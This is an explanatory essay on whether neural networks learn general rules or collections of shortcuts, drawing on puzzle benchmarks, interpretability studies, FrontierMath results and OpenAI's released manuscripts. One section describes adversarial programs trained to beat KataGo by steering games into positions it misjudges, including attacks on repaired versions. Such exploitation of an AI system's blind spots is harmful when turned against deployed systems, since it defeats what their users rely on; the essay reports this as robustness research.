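Accuracy declined gradually as each puzzle grew, then fell to nearly zero at a size that depended on the model. Near that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought even though the puzzles were getting harder. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not prevent this drop on the Tower of Hanoi, so at least part of the difficulty was in carrying out the steps.

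Success depended on more than the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. A single error rate for all steps can't explain this difference. The Tower of Hanoi follows a regular, well-known pattern, whereas a river crossing requires checking on every trip who is left with whom.

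Critics objected that the test partly measured how much a model could write. With 15 disks, a full answer has 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. Some models stopped listing moves and described the rest of the procedure, which the scoring program counted as a failure. But models were already failing with ten disks, where the answer has only 1,023 moves. A limit on answer length can't fully explain those failures, although a model that also works through every move in its chain of thought needs considerably more tokens.

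The other main objection was that some of the river crossings had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people without breaking the rules, so any answer to those versions had to score zero. This makes the results for those versions meaningless, but not the failures with three pairs.

A sudden fall in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it can happen without any change in the solver's method or its accuracy per move. A solver that gets 99.9% of moves right at every size and never corrects a mistake would complete the Tower of Hanoi 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The shrinking chains of thought are harder to explain this way and suggest that the models stopped early or took shortcuts.

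### Nine puzzles with strict checking

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and six newer or comparable models: GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen Plus. Developers have since replaced all six. The team gave each puzzle five or six levels of difficulty and wrote programs to check the answers, so models got no credit for a persuasive explanation.

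| Puzzle | Where the models failed |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All six solved levels 1 and 2; all except Gemini and DeepSeek collapsed at level 4 |
| Measuring water with two jugs | All solved levels 1 to 3, only Gemini solved level 4, and none solved level 5 |
| Boolean satisfiability: making a list of logical conditions true | Most failed from level 3; GPT-5 Pro succeeded up to level 6 |
| Jumping checkers | Several collapsed at level 2; GPT-5 Pro lasted longest |
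| Colouring a graph | Accuracy fell sharply at levels 4 and 5 |
| River crossing | Most collapsed somewhere between levels 2 and 6; Gemini and GPT-5 Pro stayed fairly reliable |
| Rubik's Cube | All solved levels 1 to 3; only DeepSeek solved level 6 |
| Sudoku | Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi solved level 1; none solved anything harder |

The ninth puzzle, in which letters stand for digits in a sum, was among the easier ones. Across all tasks, GPT-5 Pro gave valid solutions about 80% of the time, while nearly half of Kimi's attempts ended without a complete, readable answer.

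Utsho and colleagues argue that a model with a real algorithm should get worse gradually, so an abrupt collapse suggests brittle pattern matching. Their formula for long tasks, pⁿ, undermines this test, because a solver with constant accuracy per step also collapses abruptly on the Tower of Hanoi. The large differences between models are better evidence. If GPT-5 Pro can solve logical conditions at level 6, while most models start failing at level 3, those earlier failures don't mark a limit for language models in general.

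Format also affects these results. The token budget did not grow with puzzle difficulty, so some collapses may have happened because models ran out of tokens. For the Rubik's Cube, the prompt gave the sequence of turns that had scrambled the cube, so a model could solve it by undoing the turns in reverse order, without working out what the cube looked like. For Sudoku, the models had to read and write the grid as a string of 81 characters. This may partly explain the low scores, since run-together digits were also a serious obstacle for the small transformers that Satariyan and colleagues trained to multiply.

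People can also find it difficult to be exact. The paper's worked example is meant to measure 4 litres using 3-litre and 5-litre jugs, but it stops one pour short of the solution, with 2 litres in the smaller jug and 5 in the larger.

### What changes when the model can run code

Neither set of results measures what a model can do with a computer. A program that prints the moves for the Tower of Hanoi takes a few lines and works for any number of disks. The model has to get those lines right once, and the computer then produces all 32,767 moves for 15 disks without error. Two jugs that hold 100 and 200 litres have only 20,301 possible combinations of whole-litre contents, and a simple program can check them all. For such puzzles, the network's fixed depth and its errors in long lists no longer matter much, and the answer no longer has to fit into a token budget. But a network that uses a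 computer this way solves the puzzle "alone" only in the loosest sense of the word.

Some problems remain hard because nobody knows a fast method for them. Modern solvers handle many large sets of logical conditions, but every known algorithm takes exponentially long on the worst cases. A model that runs such a solver has the same limit.

The model must also describe the problem correctly. A river-crossing program that checks the banks but not the boat may return an invalid plan, however thorough its search. In the fence exercise, a program that maximises x(40 − x) will report 400 square metres whether or not that formula fits the problem. A separate program can enforce a puzzle's rules, but for many scientific or engineering questions nobody has written such a checker, and the model has to choose what to test.

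## Whether networks learn the structure of a problem or a collection of shortcuts

Suppose the farmer in the fence exercise wants two pens instead of one, separated by a third length of fence running out from the wall. The length of the plot is now 40 − 3x instead of 40 − 2x. A model that starts from the constraint that the pieces of fence add up to 40 metres will get this right. A model that has learned to write 40 − 2x whenever a problem mentions a fence and a wall will get it wrong, although both would get full marks on the original exercise.

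Some sceptics suspect that large networks learn a collection of shortcuts rather than the structure of a problem. On this view, a network gets a high average score by learning many partial rules that each work for some cases, and it fails on cases that none of them fit. Scaling would add more partial rules without ever producing a general one.

### Arguments that networks lack the right parts

*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* traces one version of this claim to Fodor, who was writing about the human brain. People can think thoughts that have never occurred to them before, such as that there are no elephants on Jupiter. Anyone who can imagine a blue block on a red one can also imagine the red one on the blue one. Fodor concluded that the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts, much as a speaker builds sentences, so that the meaning of the whole follows from the parts. If neural networks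 don't represent things this way, they should eventually reach a limit.

A related argument compares programs with circuits. A program can use a variable, a named slot that holds any value, so one instruction covers every case, whereas a circuit has separate wiring for each input. Skalse gives the example of learning to copy a string of bits with a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer receives every output of the previous layer. If all the training examples are odd numbers, the last bit is always 1, so the network can get a perfect training score by always writing 1 there. It will then fail on even numbers. Learning to copy the other bits doesn't help, because each output has its own weights. Transformers avoid this particular problem by applying the same weights at every position, and Skalse notes that some people think attention gives them something like variables.

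He finds Fodor's argument persuasive but its conclusion suspiciously strong. One commenter on the post pointed out that digital computers perform discrete logic with continuous electric currents, so continuous numbers are no obstacle in themselves. Another objected that the same reasoning would show that brains, which are also networks of neurons, can't think. Skalse replied that brains probably don't learn by gradient descent and may have some of the necessary structure from birth. The question then becomes whether gradient descent finds the rules that a network can represent, as it was with parity.

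### When a shortcut costs more than the rule

Gwern accepts that networks are "lazy" and start with shortcuts, because memorised cases and superficial features are the quickest things to learn. He argues that a general rule eventually takes less space to store than the memorised cases. But a network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so his argument applies only when there are more sums than that to learn.

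Limited storage puts strong pressure on a network to learn the rule for arithmetic with long numbers, but very little for short ones. There are 81 million products of two four-digit numbers, and each takes about 26 bits to write down. At the rate of 2 bits per parameter from earlier experiments, a complete table would fill about a billion parameters, and a table of five-digit products would fill about 130 billion. By contrast, there are only about 500,000 sums of two whole numbers that come to 1,000 or less, and a table of them would fit in 2.5 million parameters, less than a thousandth of a model with 8 billion.

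Gwern's comparison also leaves out partial rules, which cover far more cases than a table and may be much easier to learn than an exact method. A collection of partial rules that is right 99% of the time leaves few errors for training to correct.

Gwern's later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, concedes much of this. It argues that current training settles on the nearest good solution, which tends to be a mix of efficient memorisation and statistical shortcuts that works on new examples of the usual kind but doesn't generalise far beyond them. The essay proposes training networks of perhaps 10 to 100 trillion parameters on small, carefully filtered datasets, and repeatedly raising the learning rate enough to knock the network out of any solution that depends on memorised details. Gwern presents this as speculation. Even if the method worked, it would not show that scale alone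 is enough in the strict sense, because it changes the data and the training procedure as well as the size.

### Rules inside small networks

There is good evidence that networks can learn more than surface patterns. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place and flip discs on an eight-by-eight board. The transformer learned to predict legal moves without being given the board or the rules. The team then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the contents of each square from the transformer's activations, and it recovered most of the board. When they changed the activations to correspond to a different disc on one square, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the transformer was using this information to choose its moves.

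Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the complete algorithm that a one-layer transformer learned for modular addition. The task was like the one Huang and colleagues used, but with 113 numbers instead of 100. The network soon memorised its training pairs but kept failing on all other pairs. After much longer training, it began to get those right too, a delayed improvement called grokking.

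The analysis of its weights showed that the trained network represents each number as an angle on a circle. It combines the two angles with standard trigonometric identities and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where a and b are the numbers to add and k takes a handful of values. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. With a single value of k, some wrong answer would score 0.998, which is almost as good. Each k brings a different wrong answer close, so only the right one scores highly on all of them.

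Accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly, but the circular structure had been growing in the weights for some time. Part of the cause was weight decay, which penalises large parameters and therefore penalises a memorised table heavily. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that grokking can take hours even on tiny problems, so nobody could afford to train a large language model until it grokked everything. However, Huang and colleagues' larger language models made a similar switch when the sums were common enough.

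### Arithmetic from partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for a similar algorithm in ordinary language models and found a messier mechanism. They studied four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, as they answered problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out any steps. To find out which parts of a model mattered, they replaced one component's activations with those from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed.

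Nikankin and colleagues identified components of Llama 3 8B that accounted for 96% of its performance on arithmetic. About 200 units in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough to produce correct answers. One of these units responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to simpler patterns, such as an even first number. The researchers matched 91% of the important units to a recognisable pattern. Many units each raise the score of an answer such as 158 a little, and no single unit determines the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

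The team tested the explanation by switching units off. Removing all the units of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved during training, removing the 25 best-matched units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage the team examined. These results showed no sign that the model had an exact method as a backup, or that the partial rules had replaced an earlier one.

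On average, more rules applied to the problems Llama got wrong than to those it got right, but together those rules gave the correct answer slightly less support.

Partial rules can still combine into an exact method. Suppose one group of units indicates that the answer is between 150 and 180, another that it ends in 8, and another that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three. The algorithm for modular addition also combines clues, none of which is enough to determine the answer alone. It works for every pair of numbers because the clues are exact. In Llama, by contrast, some units failed to respond to problems that fitted their pattern.

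The experiment covered only numbers up to about 1,000, a range in which the general rule offers a network little advantage. All four models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models reading each digit separately might work differently. But if a model with 70 billion parameters subtracts this way, size alone evidently doesn't guarantee a clean algorithm, even for a very common task.

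### A route-finder without a map

Checking whether a model's next step is valid can greatly overstate what the model has learned. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

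A more realistic test used transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One set of routes contained only the shortest paths, another contained paths that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and a third contained random walks. The model trained on the first set had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each. All three almost always chose a legal next turn. For starting points and destinations that had not appeared together in training, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

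The team then checked whether the models recognised when two routes led to the same place. Two drivers at the same intersection with the same destination can take the same turns, however they got there. The team also forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

| Training routes | Same-place score | Valid routes, no detours | Detour chance 1% per turn | 10% | 75% |
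|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 5% | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

The shortest-path routes in training averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of them would include at least one. About a third of the first model's routes failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to make almost any route fail.

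Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the team added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

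The two larger models were the same size, so the difference between them came from their data. Random walks supplied nearly three times as many tokens, but their variety probably mattered more, because shortest paths contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. Similarly, an Othello network trained on artificially generated games coped with forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert examples may be a poor way to teach a network the rules, because experts avoid many of the situations the rules cover.

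The study also tested language models on a seating puzzle for three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined all the seats. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 21% on the equivalent of the same-place test. The best of the eight models scored 53%. Developers have since replaced all eight, but the result shows that large networks had the problem too.

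### Orbits with and without gravity

Johannes Kepler predicted the motion of the planets by fitting ellipses to their paths, decades before Isaac Newton explained those paths by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them. They trained one with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

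The researchers then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A network that already used Newton's law to predict positions should learn this from a few examples, but the predicted forces were inaccurate. A program that searches for simple formulas fitted a different law to the predictions for each of five samples of solar systems, and in some of these laws the force did not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true positions, velocities and masses, the program recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions every time.

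The test was somewhat unfair to the transformer, because a planet's positions reveal very little about its mass. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit. That could explain errors in how the predicted force depended on mass, but not why it didn't depend on distance.

In the same study, networks trained on Othello were more likely to treat two different boards as alike if both allowed the same legal moves. When the team trained the networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had discs on the wrong squares but still allowed exactly the right moves. The training objective scores only next-move predictions, so a network can leave the rest of the board vague with little effect on its score.

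Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit failure largely to how the original study encoded positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. Tokens start with random internal representations, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It learned this arrangement only roughly. A linear readout from the trained tokens captured 86% of the variation in position, but a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The network had learned roughly which quarter of the orbit a point was in, but not the finer arrangement within each quarter.

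This is very much the failure that sceptics describe, and a larger network did little to fix it. In simplified tests with one coordinate, representing each token with more than about eight numbers hardly improved the map. More data did help. The unexplained variation was proportional to

$$\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens, so doubling the bins required about 2.2 times the data for a map of the same quality. But with 7,000 bins the benefit of further data shrank as the dataset grew, and using fewer bins made a far greater difference. Supplying the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoided the problem altogether, provided that the team added some noise during training so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors.

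Even then, the network did not settle on Newton's law. When it could see 100 past positions, a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, while the force was less clear. When it could see only two, the force became almost perfectly readable and the ellipse less so. The physics explains why two positions suffice. Over a short interval h, a planet at position r moves according to

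$$r(t+h) \approx 2r(t) - r(t-h) - h^2\,\frac{GM\,r(t)}{|r(t)|^3}$$

where G is the gravitational constant and M the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun.

The network with the longer context made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. It seems wrong to call this a shortcut, since the ellipse is part of the real structure of the problem, though it would not predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a network that computes forces would work in truly unfamiliar situations.

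Their work shows that an ordinary transformer can learn the force. It doesn't show that scaling alone would have produced this result, because the researchers used their knowledge of the form of Newton's law when they chose to limit the network to two positions.

### The same picture with different insides

Two networks can also produce the same output with very different internal organisation. Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that each draw one picture by giving a colour for every point. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others by gradient descent to reproduce the same images.

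Changing a single weight in the evolved network that drew a skull could open and close the mouth, while such changes in its trained counterpart tended to distort unrelated parts of the picture together. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it splits one idea across separate parts, and entangled, because unrelated ideas share parts. They argue that large models may have the same fault, which would make it harder for them to generalise or to learn new things without damaging what they have already learned.

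This remains a hypothesis. Each trained network had to reproduce a single finished image, so its training did not reward it for representing the mouth as one thing. A language model predicts text about mouths in millions of contexts, so its training favors reusing one representation far more strongly.

### A superhuman player with a blind spot

The pattern seen in small networks also appears in KataGo, a leading open-source program for the board game Go that learned mainly by playing against itself and usually plays far better than any human. Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won over 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is superhuman, even though amateurs could beat the second program. It won by steering the game towards a kind of large connected group of stones that KataGo evaluated incorrectly, often predicting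 a win with high confidence until the position was lost.

Huang and colleagues' account of rare tasks may explain this. When KataGo plays itself, nothing leads either side to create such groups, so they are rare and correcting the misjudgement hardly improves average performance. KataGo also searches through possible continuations, so the weakness persisted even in a system that relies on more than scale.

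Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs to KataGo: adding examples of the problem positions to its training, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its usual type of network with a transformer. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still beat every repaired version, mostly by exploiting variants of the same weakness. The repaired programs had learned to handle the cases they were shown without learning the general principle, even though many human players would recognise the new cases as similar.

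### What would tell them apart, and whether it matters

A probe shows only that information is present in a network. To find out whether the network uses it, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the output changes accordingly, as in the first Othello study. Tests of behaviour can reveal more if they include cases where partial rules and the general rule give different answers, such as two routes to the same place or numbers far longer than any in training. Wei's small multiplication network passed a demanding test of the second kind. Searching for failures is also better than testing random cases, since random games would almost never have revealed KataGo's weakness.

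No such test is conclusive. A network can pass because nobody has found a case where it fails. It can also fail the force test in the orbit study despite having useful structure, if the extra training doesn't use that structure.

A commenter on Skalse's post questioned whether the distinction matters, asking why a massive ensemble of simple heuristics couldn't be intelligent. The commenter added that people navigate three dimensions easily but would struggle in ten, which suggests that human skill also rests on rules of limited range. This is a reasonable point, because if partial rules cover every case that comes up, a user has no reason to care whether the network learned a general one.

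The difference matters when errors are concentrated in particular cases. Suppose two models are each wrong 1% of the time. The first makes its errors at random, so asking it five times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to about 1 in 100,000. The second always fails on the same 1% of questions, so asking it again doesn't help. If a new use makes those questions twenty times as common, the second model's error rate rises to 20%, while the first model's stays at 1%. An opponent who can choose the questions, as in Go, can make the second model fail nearly every time.

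Hard problems may often involve unusual cases, even without an opponent. Suppose a problem has 20 independent conditions, and each takes its familiar form 95% of the time. All 20 will be familiar in only 36% of such problems. A model whose rules cover only the familiar forms could handle 95% of the conditions and still fail on almost two thirds of the problems.

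## How language models now perform on detailed work

Research mathematics is a good test of detail because one wrong step can ruin an otherwise excellent answer. The best-known measure is FrontierMath, a set of problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began in July 2025 with 50 problems by professional mathematicians. Experts can take weeks to solve one, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Two are public samples, and the original scores covered the other 48.

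| Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 2026 | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, on a corrected set of problems | 97.6% |

The last figure comes from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post about the results OpenAI published with the model. It is consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the figure to 98%.

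The corrections could explain part of the rise, but they can't explain most of it. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), so older models' right answers may have been marked wrong. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 problems. Even if it was marked wrong on all 19 faulty problems, it solved at most 18 of the other 29, or 62%.

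OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checks whether having the solutions helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the problems Epoch had kept back. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, although the difference was not statistically significant. The check did not cover Astra.

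A model could hardly reach Astra's score by getting only the broad structure of each problem right. But a program grades only the final answer, not the argument, so a model can get full marks when it relies on an unproven assumption that happens to be true. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the mathematician Jay Pantone judged earlier models' solutions to two of his problems valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Another problem writer thought models failed his problem because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it.

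### Proofs that a computer checks

Asking for a complete proof removes this gap. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 that Bloom chose from the 652 still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

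Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various set-ups, and it solved three more.

| Erdős problem | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
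|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved five of the problems, two of them on every attempt and three only on some. Epoch also made 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems, and none succeeded. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

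These scores probably understate how often a model can find a proof, because writing the proof in Lean is a large task of its own, and a model that runs out of money partway through scores zero. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points, its argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines were needed to prove one deep result that the paper could simply cite.

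The result of two in 68 also soon became outdated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release from OpenAI. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

Passing Lean's check is strong evidence that a proof is right. Epoch accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the statement Epoch supplied, uses only permitted axioms and passes a second check by Lean's core checker. But somebody has to translate the original question into Lean correctly. An AI system wrote 18 of the 68 statements, which Bloom then reviewed. If a statement had left out a condition, a correct proof of it might not have answered the original question.

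### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The October release contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. On average, each result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing *Scientific American*, reports that nearly every result came from one agent responding to one prompt.

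Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one paper and a construction that two others relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. The wrong sign was as small an error as the wrong coefficient in the fence exercise, and as damaging.

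These 17 papers are 2.4% of the release, but the overall error rate is unknown because few people have read the rest closely. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, is mostly worried about the results without one. He expects most of them to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The same article, from late November, reports that OpenAI later corrected other papers whose faults had invalidated their conclusions.

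Checking the rest by hand will be slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. The release also includes claimed solutions to famous problems, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted at the time that mathematicians had not confirmed them.

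It is hard to tell from the release how often the model succeeds. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the 4,000 problems, but it published only those it considered significant. Sutherland wants it to release the problems the model failed to solve as well. A list of failures would help, but it would have to separate the problems the model gave up on from those for which it produced a convincing but wrong proof, because the number of wrong proofs matters more to the sceptical argument.

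Even a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI announced that a model more capable than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the claim is that a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

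A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the proof in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result may well be true, but the computer's check of the code doesn't verify the proof in the paper. In late October, OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, is mathematically well defined. It had not released the 1,147-page proof, because the five physicists overseeing it first wanted to be convinced that it was correct.

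### Half a million lines of software

Language-model agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to another programming language in 11 days. The port covered about 535,000 lines, and a mistake in almost any of them could make the program crash or give wrong results.

A port suits automatic checking unusually well because the old program already defines the right behaviour. An agent can run both versions on the same input, compare the outputs and keep editing until they agree. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, also catches many small mistakes, such as a misspelt name or a number where text is required. The agents therefore only had to correct the errors that these checks revealed, rather than get every line right first time.

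Tests can confirm only the behaviour they exercise. If the port had one undetected mistake per 10,000 lines, it would contain more than 50. The old tests are also a biased sample, since programmers often write a test after finding a bug, and a translation between languages may introduce different bugs. A test that lasts a few seconds can miss memory use that grows over several days, or a security hole that only an attacker would look for. Passing every test is good evidence that models can get a very large amount of detail right when they receive feedback on where they went wrong, but weaker evidence that no mistakes remain.

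### The right formulation with the wrong numbers

The failures of the same period often look like the fence exercise. In *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind*, Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave language models business problems in words, such as how many batches of each chemical a factory should make, and had them write a program to find the best plan. An answer counted as correct only if its optimum came within one part in 10,000 of the true value, so one wrong number was usually enough to fail.

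Gao and colleagues distinguish modelling, which is choosing the right variables, objective and constraints, from binding, which is putting the right numbers in the right places. They tested Qwen2.5 models of various sizes on 1,012 problems. Nearly all the failures of the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, were modelling errors. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 86% of failures were binding errors, in which the formulation was correct but a coefficient was wrong.

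This is close to the sceptical view, but the share can rise just because a larger model makes fewer modelling errors. The larger models copied numbers better than the small ones did, and stayed accurate on longer prompts than the small ones could handle. The classification may also slightly favour the theory, because the detailed analysis is based on finding answers with the right number of variables and constraints but the wrong optimum, and a reversed inequality would produce the same pattern.

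Another experiment kept the type of problem fixed and increased only the amount of data, which lengthened the prompts from a few thousand tokens to between 23,000 and 35,000.

| Type of problem | GPT-5, small to large | GPT-5 Nano, small to large |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping goods at the lowest cost | 100% to 90% | 100% to 32% |
| Shipping with both cost and emissions to consider | 70% to 48% | 60% to 0% |
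| Staffing a queue | 80% to 66% | 56% to 0% |
| Average | 83% to 68% | 72% to 11% |

Both models solved every small shipping problem, so they could formulate the problem correctly, and their failures on large ones must come from mistakes in handling the data. Their accuracy on each number may still have been very high, because errors compound across the numbers as they do over a long chain of steps. If a large problem has 500 numbers that must all be right, a model that solves 90% of such problems gets about 99.98% of the numbers right, while one that solves 32% gets about 99.8%.

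Gao and colleagues then put the numbers in a separate file, so that the model could write code to load them instead of copying them from the prompt. This raised accuracy by 12 to 27 percentage points on the types of problem where binding was the main difficulty. The remedy is easy to apply, but it requires the data to be in an orderly file already, and in ordinary work they are often scattered through emails and reports.

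Extra training also helped, within limits. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only to extract numbers from prose enabled a second model to solve 99.2% of problems like those in the training data, but only 11.2% of problems unlike them. Some failures had nothing to do with copying. GPT-5 had the best score on routing vehicles with delivery deadlines, at 70%, and moving the data to a file did little to help with such problems. Developers have since replaced GPT-5 and the other leading models in the study, so these scores are better evidence of a kind of failure than of how well the best current models perform.

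### Chemistry in one step or several

Retrosynthesis means working backwards from a molecule to simpler ones from which a chemist could make it. In *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the molecules as strings of characters and asked them to write out the available reactions in a formal planning language, so that a conventional program could then search for a route. All seven, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, failed every time.

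Yoo and colleagues then divided the task into stages. The model matched each molecule to a short label, listed the ingredients and products of each reaction, and then wrote the planning file. When given correct results from the earlier stages, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 produced files from which the planner always found a route. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 did equally well using their own earlier results, and 98.6% of their routes matched the known one.

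Yoo and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is converting between representations, not model capacity. That is convincing for the strongest models, which already had the skills they needed. The weaker models never produced a usable plan, even with correct intermediate results, so their ability mattered a good deal too. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% of the reaction descriptions right, on average, but solved no problems, because a single bad entry can make a planning file fail. The result comes from one benchmark and doesn't show that staging would fix other failures.

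### Success half the time and success most of the time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures performance by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts this 50% horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. At 80% success, the horizon is about 3 hours. Both figures are the times the tasks take people, not how long the model runs.

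The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is larger than it would be if the chance of a fatal error were constant throughout a task. In that case, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or over 5 hours. A plausible explanation is that length is only part of what makes a task hard, so the model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones.

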